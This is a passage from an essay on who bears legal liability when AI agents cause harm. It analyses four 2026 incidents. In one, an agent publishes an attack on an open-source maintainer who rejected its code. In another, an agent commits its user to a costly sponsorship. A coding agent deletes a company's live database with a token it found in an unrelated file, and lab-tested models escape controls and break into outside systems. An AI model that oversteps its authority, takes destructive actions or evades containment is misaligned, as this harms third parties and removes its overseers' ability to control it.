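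Independent record-keeping would reduce the need for such inferences. In the packaging case, the email provider and the e-signature service probably have timestamps that neither the firm nor the builder can edit. A compulsory recorder run by an outside company would capture more, but it would also give that company the supplier's prices and the firm's correspondence. The law would have to guarantee access to the records as well as their storage. The hacker in the *Benavides* case told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

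Even a complete record can hide a decision if it is long enough. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took real programming sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. They gave eight language models the record up to that point and asked them to find the decision and the evidence for it. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, even with a tool that organised the evidence. A company's opponent may therefore struggle to find the relevant decision in a million lines of logs, even if the company has disclosed everything.

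### Choosing not to know

An operator might switch off alerts so that it can later say it knew nothing. Courts address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A firm that read reports of its agent lying, then turned off summaries of the agent's emails to avoid seeing any lies, would probably meet that test.

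The packaging owner would not count as wilfully blind, because the owner turned off approvals to stop the interruptions, not to avoid learning anything. The concept therefore doesn't cover careless people, who are probably far more common than people who deliberately avoid knowledge. Proving wilful blindness also requires evidence of motive, such as an owner writing "I'd rather not see these".

A broader rule would treat operators as knowing whatever the product's standard alerts would have shown them, so switching the alerts off would give them no legal advantage. But a builder could exploit this rule by sending 200 alerts a day, so that operators would be treated as knowing about every risk and take the blame for it. The rule would therefore have to count only alerts that a person in the operator's position could realistically have read and acted on.

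## Who had control in four incidents of 2026

We can stipulate every fact about the packaging deal. The four real incidents from 2026 are harder to analyse because much of the evidence comes from people and companies with a stake in who gets the blame.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement, and he rejected it. Shambaugh explains in his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words. Roughly a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

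The operator later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes. They had set up the agent with OpenClaw, software that people run on their own machines, and had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. The agent had its own accounts and could publish without approval. When it reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they didn't order the attack or read it before it appeared.

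The agent also used a personality file with the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Both the operator and the agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when those two lines were added. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", they pushed the agent towards conflict, perhaps without meaning to. If the agent added the line, the operator's mistake was letting it rewrite its own instructions unchecked.

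The agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, according to records that Shambaugh compiled from the code-hosting site GitHub. Such a long stretch of activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have ordered the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The operator's messages to the agent would probably show which explanation is right, but the only independent records cover the agent's activity on GitHub.

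The operator's conduct after publication is harder to excuse. They knew about the bad reaction and could have stopped the agent, but they only told it "you should act more professional" and left it running for six more days. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. A civil rule modelled on command responsibility would probably hold the operator responsible for those six days even if it excused them for the first eight hours.

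### The Davos sponsorship

The second incident is a real case much like the packaging deal. Yao, relying on a *New York Times* report from March, describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

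Nobody told the agent to buy a sponsorship, but sponsoring an event is a common way to get on its programme. Yao therefore treats the deal as an unauthorised means to Heyneman's goal and applies the contractor test. A general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment, so the result depends on two questions that Yao leaves open: whether the product had a spending cap or asked for confirmation, and whether Heyneman knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

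It would also help to know whether the businessman knew he was negotiating with software. If he did, he had good reason to ask for confirmation before relying on a promise of 24,000 francs that arrived in the middle of the night. If he didn't, he could argue that Heyneman gave the agent apparent authority by sending it to negotiate.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.

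To delete the volume, the agent used a token, a kind of key that lets software act on an account, which it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require anyone to confirm it. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

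Four companies could each have prevented this:

| Company | What it controlled | Its part in the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The task, the project's written rules, the files the agent could read, and any separate backups | Left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and had no recent backup elsewhere |
| Cursor | The coding tool's standing instructions and its blocks on risky commands | Advertised protection against destructive actions that did not stop this one |
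| Anthropic | How the model was likely to behave | Supplied a model that guessed when it should have asked |
| Railway | What the token allowed, and whether customers could undo a deletion | Let the token delete live data immediately |

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls the list a confession, but a language model writes such an explanation after it acts, and the explanation may not describe what caused the action. The rule the agent quoted about destructive actions concerned commands for git, a system that tracks versions of code, so read literally it didn't cover a cloud host's storage.

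The rules were only text for the model to follow, whatever they covered. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its written instructions but never exceeded the access it had been given. PocketOS had exercised some control by writing rules, but removing the token would have protected the database even from an agent that ignored all of them.

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and puts off the question of the model developer's responsibility. He says PocketOS created the token only to manage web addresses and had no warning that it could delete live data. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab accepts that the token had access to the whole account and that the set-up process didn't make the alternatives obvious. But Abdelwahab says Railway already offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project and environment, whereas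 Crane says tokens couldn't be limited in this way.

Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped. None of the types Abdelwahab lists is limited to particular operations, such as managing web addresses. A token for managing the live site's addresses would presumably need access to the live environment, so it might still have been able to delete the data there.

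Railway could easily have prevented the harm. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the interface that the agent used deleted volumes at once. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to that interface within days. It had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which described Railway as appearing to admit some culpability. Only Railway could reverse the loss, and for more than 30 hours it couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

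Any one of the four companies could have saved the database, so Chockler and Halpern's measure could give each a degree of responsibility of 1, which doesn't help divide the blame.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests of their cybersecurity abilities. The systems included those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *They can book trips and manage work projects* (Chesterman, 2026) says the models evaded technical controls and worked together through channels they weren't supposed to use. In its August review, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

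OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. It trained the models, chose the tests, and built the barriers meant to contain them. No customer had written a vague instruction or switched off an approval step. OpenAI had given the models tasks that involved hacking but had not permitted them to attack anybody outside the test.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI could have done once the models were out. In November, OpenAI described a 35-second stop, but a court couldn't tell from that how quickly anyone noticed in July that a test had gone wrong. A court would also want to know what OpenAI had learned from earlier incidents. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. If OpenAI knew about this before the July tests, it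 would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

### The operators' control compared

| Incident | Right to control | Capacity to control | Exercised control | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh | High | High, including for six days afterwards | Low, unless the operator ordered the attack | Middling, or high if the operator ordered it |
| Davos | High | High before bedtime, almost none overnight | One request | Middling |
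| PocketOS | High over the agent, low over Railway's system | High beforehand, almost none during the nine seconds | A task and some written rules | Middling, and shared with three other companies |
| Hugging Face | High | High beforehand, unclear after the escape | Designed the tests and the barriers | High |

Every operator had the right to control its agent, so that right does little to distinguish the cases. The capacity to control the agent distinguishes them better, but only once a time for measuring it is chosen. Heyneman and PocketOS could do almost nothing when the harm occurred, although both could have set limits beforehand. The operator in the Shambaugh case could have intervened before, during and after the attack.

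Ranking the operators by exercised control gives the most troubling result. PocketOS wrote rules for its agent, while the operator who told an agent not to ask questions did much less to control it. If liability simply rose with exercised control, PocketOS could owe a larger share than that operator.

### Whom each view would hold responsible

| Incident | Liability follows control | Operators answer regardless | Developers answer | Someone must keep control |
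|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh | The operator, or developers under a contractor test | The operator | OpenClaw's developers and perhaps the model companies | The operator |
| Davos | Heyneman or the product's builder, depending on the settings | Heyneman | The builder | Whoever left the agent free to promise large sums |
| PocketOS | All four companies, in shares | PocketOS | Cursor and Anthropic | PocketOS, and arguably Railway |
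| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Under all four views, OpenAI is responsible for the Hugging Face incident, because the usual dispute between operator and developer doesn't arise. The views could still differ on how much OpenAI owes. A sliding scale that measured control after the models escaped might reduce OpenAI's share, and Hugging Face would bear the rest because there is no other company to pay it. Measuring OpenAI's capacity for control when it designed the tests would avoid that result.

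In the Shambaugh case, three of the views place responsibility mainly on the operator. Yao is more willing to blame the developers, and would consider holding them primarily liable if their system let an agent publish harmful claims without review. But this operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. It seems unfair to hold a model company responsible for failing to supervise the agent under those conditions. Yao's argument applies better to OpenClaw's developers, because they decided how easily an agent could publish unreviewed posts and edit its own personality file.

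The operator also seems to have been a hobbyist. If strict liability applied only to businesses, the operator would be liable only for their own carelessness. That wouldn't be hard to show, since they told an agent with its own blog to handle disputes with strangers without asking, and then did very little for six days. Shambaugh would still have to show that the post contained false statements of fact, because American defamation law generally protects opinions, however harsh.

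Finding the defendant could be harder than proving carelessness. Shambaugh has a few clues about where the operator lives but has chosen not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. He wants laws that make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners. All the views that blame the operator need some form of traceability, because a rule about who should pay is of little use to a victim who can't find that person.

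The views differ most on PocketOS. Under strict operator liability, PocketOS would be liable to the car rental firms. This fits the commercial relationship, since the firms bought their service from PocketOS and had no dealings with Cursor or Railway. PocketOS could then try to recover money from the other companies. Under developer liability, the rental firms would claim against Cursor and Anthropic, but the EU's Product Liability Directive wouldn't help them because it doesn't cover a company's lost business data.

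Neither of these views clearly covers Railway, which neither ran nor built the agent. A sliding scale handles this case better because it can assign a share of responsibility to anyone who had control over the risk. The 48-hour delay is a strong argument for giving Railway a substantial share.

### Missing facts and disputed principles

Better records would end some of these disagreements. If the operator's messages showed that the operator had ordered the agent to attack Shambaugh, few people would deny that the operator was responsible. In the Davos case, most people would hold Heyneman mainly responsible if he had dismissed a clear warning that the agent could commit him to any sum. For PocketOS, it would help to see the screen on which somebody created the token and to know which of Cursor's protections were on.

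Even a perfect log would not settle other disagreements. Suppose the log confirmed everything the Shambaugh operator said and showed that the agent itself had written the line "Don't stand down". People who favour the contractor test could still say that the operator set only a harmless goal and didn't choose the means. Supporters of operator liability would reply that the operator chose to release the agent, and that Shambaugh never agreed to take part in the experiment.

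Or suppose the product that Heyneman used had offered no cap and no approval step. Supporters of operator liability would still hold him liable to the organisers and leave him to sue the builder. Supporters of developer liability would let the organisers sue the builder directly. Both groups might want the builder to bear the final cost, but they disagree about who should have to sue it and who should bear the loss if it can't pay.

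Even the agreement about OpenAI might not hold if the company had followed the best known containment practices. Under strict liability it would still pay Hugging Face, whereas under an ordinary negligence rule it might owe nothing. Supporters of the fourth view would ask whether OpenAI should have run the tests at all if nobody could reliably contain the models.

### What courts and regulators have decided

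As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on who was liable in any of the four incidents. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) considered the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins in August and concluded that nobody could yet say. California's AB 316 would stop a defendant from arguing simply that the agent acted by itself, but it doesn't determine which defendant should pay.

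People have dealt with the smaller cases privately so far. Heyneman's payment comes closest to a settlement. The Shambaugh operator offered a conditional apology, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and the agent's GitHub account is no longer active. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit among the developments in the OpenAI case.

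Official action is most advanced in the EU. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic received them because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission is also looking into the May incident involving the German website.

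Formal cases could open in December or slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Each company could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It has therefore not found that either company broke the law.

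However much control they kept, the companies could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Timing could matter too, because the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

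If the Act applies, the Commission's questions come closest to the fourth view, because they concern the precautions each company had in place before anyone was harmed. A finding against OpenAI might help Hugging Face prove carelessness in a civil claim, but the fine wouldn't compensate Hugging Face for its losses.
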